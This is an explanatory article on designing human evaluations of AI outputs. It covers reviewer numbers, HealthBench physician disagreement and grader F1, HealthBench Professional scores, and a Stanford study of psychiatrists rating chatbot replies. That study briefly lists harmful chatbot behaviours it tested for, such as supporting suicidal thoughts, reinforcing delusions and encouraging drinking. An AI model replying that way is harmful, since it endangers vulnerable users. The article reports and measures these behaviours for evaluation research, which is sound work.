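Another team at Google recommends a single reviewer per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses real judgements by professional translators, who had marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents from English into German and Chinese. Three translators had judged each document. The researchers repeatedly sampled these judgements to create smaller studies, then checked whether systems that differed significantly in one study were ranked in the same order in a second. Rankings were consistently more stable with one translator per document than with two translators per document and half as many documents.

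This doesn't contradict the simulations, because Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores, and the formula above favours more items for averages. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours more items when budgets are large, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not suit less expert reviewers, and they never tested more than two reviewers per item.

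The researchers also found that having the same translator judge every system's version of a document made rankings for translation into German about twice as stable as assigning translations without restriction. This required no extra judgements.

### When the same reviewer judges many items

The *Forest vs Tree* simulator generates each item's responses independently, as if no reviewer ever judged two items. Real reviewers judge many, and they carry their preferences from one to the next. If R people share the work and differ in how strongly they favour one model, the formula needs a third term, V_people / R. If V_people is 0.1 and five people do all the judging, this term is 0.02, eight times the 0.0025 from the other two terms in the plan with 333 questions. Adding questions won't reduce it, but spreading the work over more people will.

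Pandita, Welty and colleagues took this into account in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They resampled real ratings instead of generating them from a fitted model. In one version they ignored who had given each rating, and in another they kept together each reviewer's ratings across all of DICES-350 or across a batch of 20 toxicity comments.

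Keeping track of the reviewers raised the total number of judgements needed to separate the models. On the toxicity data, this total rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for a metric that, like total variation, compares the full spread of labels. For that second metric, the best number of reviewers per item also rose, from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data and from 40 to 100 on DICES-350. For accuracy on the toxicity data, one reviewer per item was still best.

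Those results are for noise of 0.3 in model B. With noise of 0.2, which makes the models harder to tell apart, comparing their accuracy on DICES-350 took 25,000 judgements when the researchers ignored reviewers' identities. When they kept track of identities, even 50,000 weren't enough. 1,000 judgements are therefore too few for a developer who wants to detect small differences in accuracy.

The exact numbers of reviewers are less certain. Only five people judged each toxicity comment, so a simulated panel of 20 includes the same people several times. Pandita and colleagues call this oversampling a "sub-optimal proxy" for a truly large panel. When they cut DICES-350 down to five reviewers, its results resembled those for the toxicity data, which suggests that the size of the original pool affects the results.

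### What the simulations leave out

Taken literally, the table recommends testing a toxicity classifier on eight comments. That can work in the simulator because model B differs from model A only by random noise, which a few items with many reviews each can reveal. A real model might handle ordinary insults well but fail on coded ones, and eight comments might not include any coded insults. *Forest vs Tree* acknowledges that it tried only one kind of noise and that nobody has yet checked its recommendations by collecting new data. A developer should first decide which kinds of item the test has to cover, then use the simulator only to divide the remaining budget.

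The simulator also can't detect bias that the reviewers share, because it treats their responses as the standard. If most reviewers miss a coded insult, model A misses it equally often and still counts as ideal.

The simulations also simplify cost by treating every judgement as equally expensive, whoever makes it and whether or not the item is new. Three physicians could each judge the same 333 medical answers. A plan with twenty reviewers per answer needs twenty physicians, and a developer may not find that many in a narrow specialty. But if each item is a long conversation that someone has to write or collect, new items are expensive, and it may be better to pay for more judgements of existing ones.

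### One expert or a panel

*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), on the machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain's website, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. The expert can take advice but has the final say on what counts as a good output, which prevents conflicting labels and long arguments. A company that thinks it needs five experts to judge one interaction may have made its product too broad. The article allows for several reviewers in larger organisations, especially those that work across cultures, and recommends measuring how well those reviewers agree.

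This advice comes from practice and has no data behind it, but it makes sense for a company that is still finding and fixing faults. A psychologist who reads 300 replies will probably notice more kinds of failure than twenty psychologists who all read the same 15. One accountable person also suits questions the company has to settle for itself, such as Tallam's example of when to offer a refund.

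A single expert can't reliably predict how different people will receive a reply. One reviewer could not have shown how much Black and white reviewers differed over the "lynching tree" reply in DICES-350. The expert's biases also become the company's standard, and the company has no other reviewer's ratings to compare with the expert's to reveal them.

Riley and colleagues recommend one reviewer per item, but their results don't support relying on one person for all the items either, since six or seven translators shared the work in each language. Their data do suggest that relying on fewer people is safe when reviewers largely agree on the overall ranking of the systems. Concentrating the work among fewer translators made the rankings more stable for Chinese, where the translators largely agreed, and less stable for German, where they agreed less. A company could check for such agreement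 cheaply by having a second expert judge 50 of the same outputs without seeing the first expert's labels. If the two largely agree on which version of the product is better, one of them can probably do the rest.

### How published studies divide their judgements

In the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues analysed, the median number of outputs was 170. With the usual three reviewers per output, that would be about 510 judgements. In the *Forest vs Tree* simulations, 510 judgements were too few for the accuracy measure on the toxicity data, DICES-350 and D3code, and three reviewers per item were far from the best number for the total variation measure. The comparison is rough because the papers covered many different tasks.

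Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, 15% didn't give the number of outputs and 23% didn't give the number of reviewers. None of them used power analysis, which estimates before a study how much data is needed to detect a difference of a given size. Google has published its simulator's code, so researchers with some earlier ratings could use it for this purpose.

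More than half of the papers (54%) did not report agreement between reviewers. Earlier surveys found even less reporting. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review in which 18% of 135 papers included an analysis of agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found one in 12 of 44 papers on summaries of long texts. The surveys covered different kinds of paper, so they are only weak evidence that reporting has improved. Some of the omissions may be harmless, because an agreement statistic is not very informative when reviewers settled every case by discussion. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however thin, so their figures probably make reporting in the field look better than it is.

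Only about 30% of the papers explained how the researchers resolved disagreements. The most common method was a majority vote.

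## HealthBench: physicians judging medical answers

For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in May 2025, physicians wrote down in advance what a good answer to each question should contain. A model grader checks new answers against these criteria, since a panel of physicians can't read every answer from every new model. Physicians also judged a sample of answers so that OpenAI could compare the grader with them. OpenAI published those judgements, and other researchers have used them to study how often and why experts disagree about medical answers.

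### How the rubrics work

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, and 262 physicians who have practised across 60 countries helped to build it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to expose models' weaknesses. The model being tested writes the next reply to the user. The rubrics for scoring the replies contain 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation, and each carries between −10 and +10 points.

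Suppose a user writes that an hour ago they suddenly got the worst headache of their life, and asks which painkiller to take. A headache like that can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. This invented rubric scores one possible answer:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains that the headache could mean bleeding around the brain | +5 | Yes | 5 |
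| Asks about other symptoms, such as a stiff neck | +3 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin, which can make bleeding worse | −8 | Yes | −8 |
| Says that the headache is probably a migraine | −6 | No | 0 |

The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points, so this answer gets 9/20, or 45%. Without the sentence about ibuprofen, it would have got 85%. An answer that diagnosed a migraine and recommended ibuprofen in plain language would get −12/20, or −60%. Only the average over all the conversations has a minimum of zero.

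The number of points for each criterion is also a medical judgement. An answer that says only "go to an emergency department now" gets 10/20 if a strict grader withholds the points for plain language. An answer that meets the other three positive criteria but suggests seeing a doctor next week also gets 10/20, though following it could kill the user. Such failures don't show up in averages, so OpenAI also measures the quality of a model's worst answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

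Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation each, but 34 are general enough to use in many. These cover, for example, whether an answer refers an emergency to a doctor or asks for missing information. Several physicians endorsed each of the 34, which OpenAI calls consensus criteria.

### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians on the consensus criteria. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, which physicians marked as met or not met. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases, usually two per case. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgements.

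F1 combines precision and recall. For the label "not met", precision is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the physicians agree with, and recall is the share of the physicians' "not met" verdicts that the grader also gives.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the two labels count equally even though physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44 because its F1 for "not met" would be zero.

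Invented figures for 1,000 judgements show what a score near 0.709 can look like:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 670 | 100 | 770 |
| Physician: not met | 105 | 125 | 230 |

F1 is 0.87 for "met" and 0.55 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.71. This grader matches the physicians on almost 80% of judgements but detects only 54% of the failures they marked.

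Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases. If one physician says "met" and the other says "not met", the grader has to disagree with one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the grader's seemingly low score of 0.709 mostly reflects this limit rather than a weakness of the model.

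The figures support only part of that conclusion. The estimates here assume, for simplicity, that every case had exactly two judgements. One physician graded against the other would have had a macro F1 of about 0.68, so GPT-4.1 was about as good as a single physician. But a grader that sided with the physicians whenever they agreed would have scored between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it judged the cases where they disagreed. GPT-4.1 scored well below that, so it must also have made mistakes on cases where the physicians agreed.

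Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the grader. These figures are probably macro F1, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians depending on the conversation's theme. They can't be ordinary percent agreement across all cases, which was 77.5% between physicians. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement was modest, with a kappa of about 0.36.

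The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. Nearly all HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation, and the grader may be better or worse at applying those. If the grader consistently scored one style of answer too generously, that would matter more than random errors.

### Why physicians disagreed

The OpenAI team listed many possible reasons for disagreement, including vague criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in physicians' specialties and tolerance of risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each one mattered. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted this model to the 60,896 judgements:

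judgement = average + physician's leniency + how easy the criterion is to meet + remainder

| Source | Share of the variance in judgements |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The physicians differed little in leniency. The average physician marked about 76% of criteria as met, and the standard deviation between physicians was under 7 percentage points. The criterion's share of the variance in answers shows only that some criteria are easier to meet than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed whether physicians disagreed, rather than what they answered, the criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

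The paper treats the whole 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because its statistical model has no term for answer quality. If one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians may agree completely about both, but the difference between the answers still ends up in the 81.8%.

The split rate gives a rough way to separate disagreement over particular cases from real differences between cases. Pairs of yes-or-no judgements differ 22.5% of the time, and the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.1125. This is 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 60% for disagreement over particular cases, which is by far the largest part. Real differences between cases account for another 22% or so.

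This explains why the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians. Even if all 186 physicians had been equally lenient, the rate would have fallen by only about 0.9 points, from 22.5% to 21.6%. One physician may be stricter than another about one answer and more lenient about the next, so there is no consistently strict group to remove. A developer who screened physicians for leniency would lose experts with hardly any improvement in agreement.

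Medical specialty didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Physicians split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, but no two of the 26 specialties differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Physicians judging within their own specialty seemed to disagree as often as others, but the evidence is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgement than on factual ones.

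Missing information had a clearer effect. For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the question involved any uncertainty and, if so, whether more information could resolve it:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
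| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of split cases divided by the share of unanimous ones. They are about 2.55 times as high when something is missing or ambiguous (0.28/0.72 = 0.39) as when there is no uncertainty (0.132/0.868 = 0.15).

Genuine medical uncertainty may have made no difference because physicians can agree on how a model should handle it. If trials of a treatment have produced conflicting results, for example, they can agree that a good answer says so. But if a user asks whether a cold remedy is safe with "my tablets" without naming them, one physician may think the model has to ask which tablets, while another accepts a general warning. Each physician may also picture a different patient.

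Developers could reduce this disagreement by filling in the missing details, but that would sometimes defeat the purpose of the test, because asking for context is one of the skills HealthBench measures. Physicians also disagreed most on that theme, splitting on 30% of cases. For those conversations, a criterion that specifies what the model has to ask may work better. Neither change is likely to remove most of the disagreement, since the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

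A developer might also want to predict which cases will divide physicians and send only those to a larger panel. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this with features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, and got an ROC AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method that used the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion did no better than guessing. Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, but the researchers measured quality by the physicians' votes, so a developer could identify those answers only after physicians had reviewed them.

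### What two judgements per case can't show

Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases. When they disagree, there is no majority to show which of them holds the unusual view. Two physicians can also agree on a case that other physicians would dispute. For example, if 70% of physicians would mark a criterion as met, two chosen at random would agree 58% of the time.

Very different patterns of disagreement could therefore produce the same overall split rate. If physicians divided 87% to 13% on every case, pairs would split about 22.5% of the time, which would suggest that physicians make occasional slips. The rate would be the same if they divided evenly on 45% of cases and agreed completely on the rest, which would suggest that they are deeply divided about nearly half of the cases. Ten judgements on each of a few hundred cases would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

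No physician judged the same case twice, so the data also can't be used to separate stable opinions from inconsistency. Gordon and colleagues could do this for toxic comments because they had repeated labels. Inconsistency may be considerable. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline finding. More judgements per case would average out much of the disagreement if the HealthBench physicians were similarly inconsistent, but would only measure the division more precisely if their opinions were stable.

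The outlier test is also less informative than it looks, because each case has two votes and deleting one leaves nothing to compare the other with. The small differences in leniency are better evidence that outliers weren't the cause.

Having a third physician judge every case would have increased the number of judgements by nearly 50%. Limiting this to the 6,600 or so split cases would have added only 11% and given each of them a majority. That would have been worth the extra work, although it would not have caught cases where the first two physicians made the same mistake.

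### HealthBench Professional

When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%. Models have since become hard to tell apart on it. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested eight current models on HealthBench and dropped the benchmark from its index because the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points.

OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. Its 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 conversations between physicians and chatbots, cover medical consultations, writing and documentation, and research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each task over three phases of adjudication. Physicians who disagree about what matters therefore have to settle on a single list of criteria before any scoring starts. They may still disagree about whether a given answer meets those criteria, and the final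 rubric doesn't record the views they rejected.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch. OpenAI had also asked physicians to write answers, with unlimited time and access to the internet:

| Who or what wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
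| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI included 3.5 times the normal proportion of the hardest conversations, and in about a third of the tasks physicians had deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the product's answers would be bad in ordinary use. If anything, this selection of tasks should have favoured the physicians who wrote answers, because nobody had looked for their weaknesses. But OpenAI designed the test, tested its own product on it, and had GPT-5.4, the winning model, grade the answers, including its own.

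Newer models score higher. Vellum, a software company, reproduces figures from OpenAI in which GPT-6 Astra scores 63.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 60.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5. But LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, a public leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0, which would put it ahead of Astra. Another leaderboard, LLM Reference, warns that OpenAI and Anthropic score the test differently and that their figures aren't comparable.

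Details of the procedure can easily move a score by that much. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system that their company, TietAI, built from several cooperating AI agents. One version scored 58.5 when GPT-5 graded it and 66.0 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The user asks a follow-up question in 115 of the 525 tasks, and the system's score fell by 5 to 6 points when it saw only the user's last message. Scores also vary by chance. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the standard error of their system's score at about 2.3 points, so the 2.9-point gap between Astra and Sol isn't strong evidence that Astra gives better medical answers.

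*InclusionMed* has the most useful independent results, because the group ran every model under the same procedure, eight times per task. However, it kept GPT-5.4 as the grader, so any bias of the grader's would remain. The group breaks the scores down by type of task. These are the medians for the ten models with the highest overall scores in its index:

| Type of task | Median score |
|---|---|
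| Communicating with patients | 69.1 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 60.6 |
| Internal medicine | 58.2 |
| Clinical decisions | 55.5 |
| Psychiatry | 49.4 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 |

All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. A developer choosing a model to help doctors plan treatment would learn little from how well it explains things to patients. Of the categories in the table, the models differed most on psychiatry, where scores ranged from 23.0 to 70.2, and on safety and ethics, where they ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Blocked requests may explain part of these gaps, since the group counted a task as failed if the provider's safety filter still blocked it after ten retries. Some categories are also small. The five tests in the group's index contain only 32 tasks on communicating with patients in total.

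Seven of the ten models scored lowest on the rubric criteria for gathering and clarifying information. The median model met 66.1% of these criteria by weight, compared with 79.7% of those for adapting advice to the patient's circumstances and local resources. Physicians in the original HealthBench had disagreed most about asking for context, so the low scores may be partly due to the criteria.

### When models outscore physicians

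The physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't show that they know less medicine than GPT-5.4. A rubric lists everything that several physicians, with time to think, considered worth including. A physician answering a colleague's question may write three good sentences and leave out what the colleague already knows. OpenAI also pointed out in 2025 that physicians don't normally write chat replies to medical questions. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for answer length, which should reduce the disadvantage of short answers but can't remove it, because they still omit things the rubric lists.

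Physicians' answers also score low when other physicians grade them. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese test of 2,500 medical cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians judged that these answers met 34% of the criteria. The eleven models in the study met 39.6% to 52.1%. The physicians' and models' scores aren't directly comparable, because a model graded the models' answers and the sets of cases differed. But the 34% result suggests that physicians' low score on HealthBench Professional isn't simply a result of using a model as the grader.

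OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. Physicians answered typical health questions without using AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those of models. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above the physicians on every criterion. It also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for context less often than the physicians did. OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model, and physicians may recognise a chatbot's style anyway. The company also uses feedback from its network of physicians to improve its models, so GPT-5.5 Instant had probably received much more feedback on what such a panel prefers than the physicians who wrote the competing answers.

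Experts can still judge answers that are better than their own, because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. A physician who forgot to mention a drug interaction will usually see that it matters when a model mentions it. Physicians can also catch errors such as a wrong dose, even when the model does well on average. Improving the answers is harder. In OpenAI's tests of September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, but by April 2025 the newer models' unedited answers scored higher than the physicians' answers.

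Rubrics are less useful for judging an answer that goes beyond what the physicians know. If a model mentions a relevant new trial that none of the rubric's writers had heard of, it earns no points. If the writers all share an outdated belief, the correct answer loses points. A model with a perfect score would have said everything the physicians thought of, and the test couldn't show whether a later model was better. Checking criteria against current clinical guidelines would bring in evidence from outside the panel. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a critique of HealthBench by Mutisya and colleagues, who argue that relying on expert opinion instead of guidelines may also increase disagreement. But guidelines don't cover every question, and they can be out of date too.

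Neither test measures what happens to patients. In the headache example, the user benefits only if they read the advice, believe it and go to hospital. A long answer might score highly for its explanation, questions and list of symptoms, yet make the instruction to go to hospital easy to miss. The physicians who wrote the rubric would not find out if the user missed it.

OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT for Clinicians before launch has the same limitation. Physicians tried the product in their everyday clinical work and rated 99.6% of the responses in 6,924 conversations as safe and accurate. These ratings are reassuring about obvious errors, but they record the physicians' opinions of the responses, not how their patients fared. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, whose own product did well on HealthBench Professional, write that such results can't replace trials with clinicians or studies of real outcomes. To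 find out whether a model's advice improves health, researchers would have to give it to some people and not to others, then compare how often each group got the right treatment in time.

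## Clinicians judging replies to people in distress: the Stanford and OpenAI reviews

The HealthBench physicians could often appeal to a medical fact, such as the effect of ibuprofen on bleeding. Clinicians have fewer such facts to rely on when judging a chatbot's reply to someone who feels hopeless or hears voices, because much depends on the reply's tone and how firmly it steers the person towards help. Researchers at Stanford University found that three psychiatrists agreed poorly about such replies. OpenAI's clinicians seemed to agree better, and they found the company's newer model much improved, but they answered a simpler question.

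### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, nine for each of ten ways a chatbot might do harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with a delusion or encouraging someone to keep drinking. The messages varied in severity and directness. One user writes openly about drinking far more than before, while another mentions only that an after-work routine has become more "elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, producing 360 replies.

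Three psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two of the factors are how bad any harm could be and how likely the user is to act on harmful content. "Boundaries" covers whether the chatbot makes its limits clear and recommends professional help when the user needs it. "Actionability" covers whether it suggests practical next steps and gives some hope. Before rating the replies, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes in a calibration session, where they went through the scales, rated practice replies and discussed their differences.

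The table shows their agreement on each factor. The last column shows how many similar psychiatrists' ratings would need to be averaged to reach an ICC of 0.75, calculated with the formula explained below.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 16 |
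| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 9 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 8 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 | 9 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. No single psychiatrist's ratings reached 0.40 on any factor. Some disagreement was predictable, since psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

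### Reading the harm and boundaries scores

Jafari and colleagues describe the direction of the harm scales inconsistently. In their rubric, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so higher scores are better. In their results, they write that higher scores mean more harm. The psychiatrists almost certainly used the rubric's direction, because they had its descriptions in front of them as they rated. Their ratings also averaged about 4 or more on both harm factors. If higher scores meant more harm, the psychiatrists would have thought the typical reply from these models could kill someone, which is hard to believe.

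The slip reverses one of the findings. Psychiatrist C gave the highest harm scores, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that C considered the replies more dangerous than the others did. But higher scores on the rubric mean safer replies, so C considered them safer than the others did.

The high averages may also help explain the low ICCs for harm, since an ICC falls when the items barely differ. On a five-point scale, severity ratings for GPT-5's replies were on average only 0.37 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings, compared with 0.92 points for boundaries.

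The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries means that the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues explain that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. The psychiatrists may have ranked the replies in opposite orders, but a difference in strictness alone can also make alpha negative. Suppose psychiatrist A gives every reply a 4 and C gives every reply a 2. They differ on every reply, but two ratings drawn at random from the pool differ only half the time. The observed disagreement is therefore twice the expected, and alpha is 1 − 2 = −1, although neither psychiatrist has ranked any reply above another.

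The real ratings were close to this example. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4 (96%) and to 169 of the other 190 (89%), so C's score hardly depended on A's. The two disagreed about how much a chatbot has to do to pass, but it is hard to tell from their ratings whether they would have disagreed over which replies were better.

### What averaging can do

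Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the pooled ICC from 0.269 to 0.525. The general formula is:

ICC of the average of k reviewers = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

For three psychiatrists this gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525. Eight would reach 0.746 and nine 0.768, so a developer who wanted 0.75 would need about nine, or 32 for boundaries alone. These estimates assume that further psychiatrists would differ from each other about as much as these three did, and a sample of three is weak evidence for that.

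A high ICC for the average means that another panel of the same size would produce similar scores, but not that any psychiatrist holds the standard those scores imply. Suppose a reply contains no disclaimer but sensibly advises the user to see a doctor. Psychiatrist A gives it a 4 for boundaries, C gives it a 2, and the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer and is still a little too directive, which neither psychiatrist believes. If a hundred psychiatrists rated the reply, and half agreed with A and half with C, the average would still be 3 and would be very reliable. The developer would learn more from knowing that half of the psychiatrists insist on a disclaimer.

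Jafari goes further in Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, arguing that if experts disagree, averaging the scores of 3, 10 or 1,000 of them steers a model towards "no one's ideal at all". That can happen, but not always. Training on average scores pushes a model towards replies with a high average, which everybody may like. If the reply in the example included a disclaimer that it came from a chatbot and couldn't replace a clinician, C might raise their score to 4, and A would have no obvious reason to lower theirs. The average would rise to 4, and the model would learn to add a disclaimer that suits both psychiatrists.

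Averaging clinicians' scores does more damage when one penalises what another rewards. For example, one may want the chatbot to give a crisis number at the first hint of danger, while another thinks this makes people close the chat. An average score hides the fact that someone has to choose between the two approaches.

Stanford University also reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference talk, and that the audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives no figures for the split, so the poll suggests only that the disagreement isn't limited to these three people.

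### The conversations that divided them most

To compare types of conversation, Jafari and colleagues calculated the average distance of each reply's ratings from their mean. Ratings of 5, 4 and 3, for example, have a mean of 4 and an average distance of 0.67.

Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm caused more disagreement than any other category. In their table, however, disagreement was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points) than for suicidal thoughts (0.598). The difference is negligible, so psychosis divided the psychiatrists about as much as suicide did. Self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564) came next. The other six risks were all between 0.461 and 0.495, with ADHD the lowest.

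The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), which is statistically significant but small. The two categories also come from opposite ends of a list of ten, which makes a significant result easier to find, and each contains only nine different messages. The replies that divided the psychiatrists most are better evidence that suicide is especially hard to judge, since seven of the top ten concerned suicide or self-harm. But these figures combine all eight factors, so they don't show whether the psychiatrists disagreed about the danger of a reply or about its tone.

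How much the psychiatrists disagreed also depended on the model. GPT-5's replies divided them most on boundaries, and Grok-4's on empathy. Developers therefore need to measure agreement again when the model changes.

### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good reply. Psychiatrist A put safety first and began with the question "could this hurt someone?" A reply that did no harm generally passed, even if it missed an opportunity to do more. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure because the person might leave and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's cultural context and had the most demanding standards for empathy and boundaries. Their average ratings were as follows:

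| Factor | A: safety | B: engagement | C: cultural context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

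The outlooks explain some of these scores well, especially C's low scores for boundaries, but explain others less well. B, who worried about cold replies, gave the lowest scores on both harm factors, although one might have expected A, the safety-first psychiatrist, to be the strictest. Jafari and colleagues attribute A's high ratings to the safety-first outlook, because replies passed if they were harmless. But the same outlook could also have explained low ratings.

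Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, so nobody can tell whether A was lenient because of a safety-first philosophy or is simply a lenient person. Their specialties could also matter, since A specialises in child and adolescent psychiatry, B in adult psychiatry, and C practises both. The researchers asked the psychiatrists why their ratings had differed, and analysed the interviews to explain disagreements they had already found. People can usually give coherent reasons for their choices afterwards, whether or not those reasons guided them at the time. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so some of what looks like a difference in outlook may be occasion noise, although C's 332 identical scores for boundaries clearly aren't.

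The eight factors also produced fewer than eight separate judgements. Ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so a single harm scale would have served almost as well. B's ratings of empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901, which suggests that one overall impression drove both. The correlation was 0.397 for A and only 0.051 for C. Jafari and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the psychiatrists had different ideas of how the factors relate. But C's figure had to be low, because C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries.

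Part of the problem was missing information, which had also divided the HealthBench physicians. The psychiatrists saw only one message and one reply, with nothing about the user's age, history or support at home. B said that the same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, so each reviewer has to imagine the person receiving it. A added that some harm takes a long time to appear. For example, telling someone that they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

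### Whether a clearer rule would remove the disagreement

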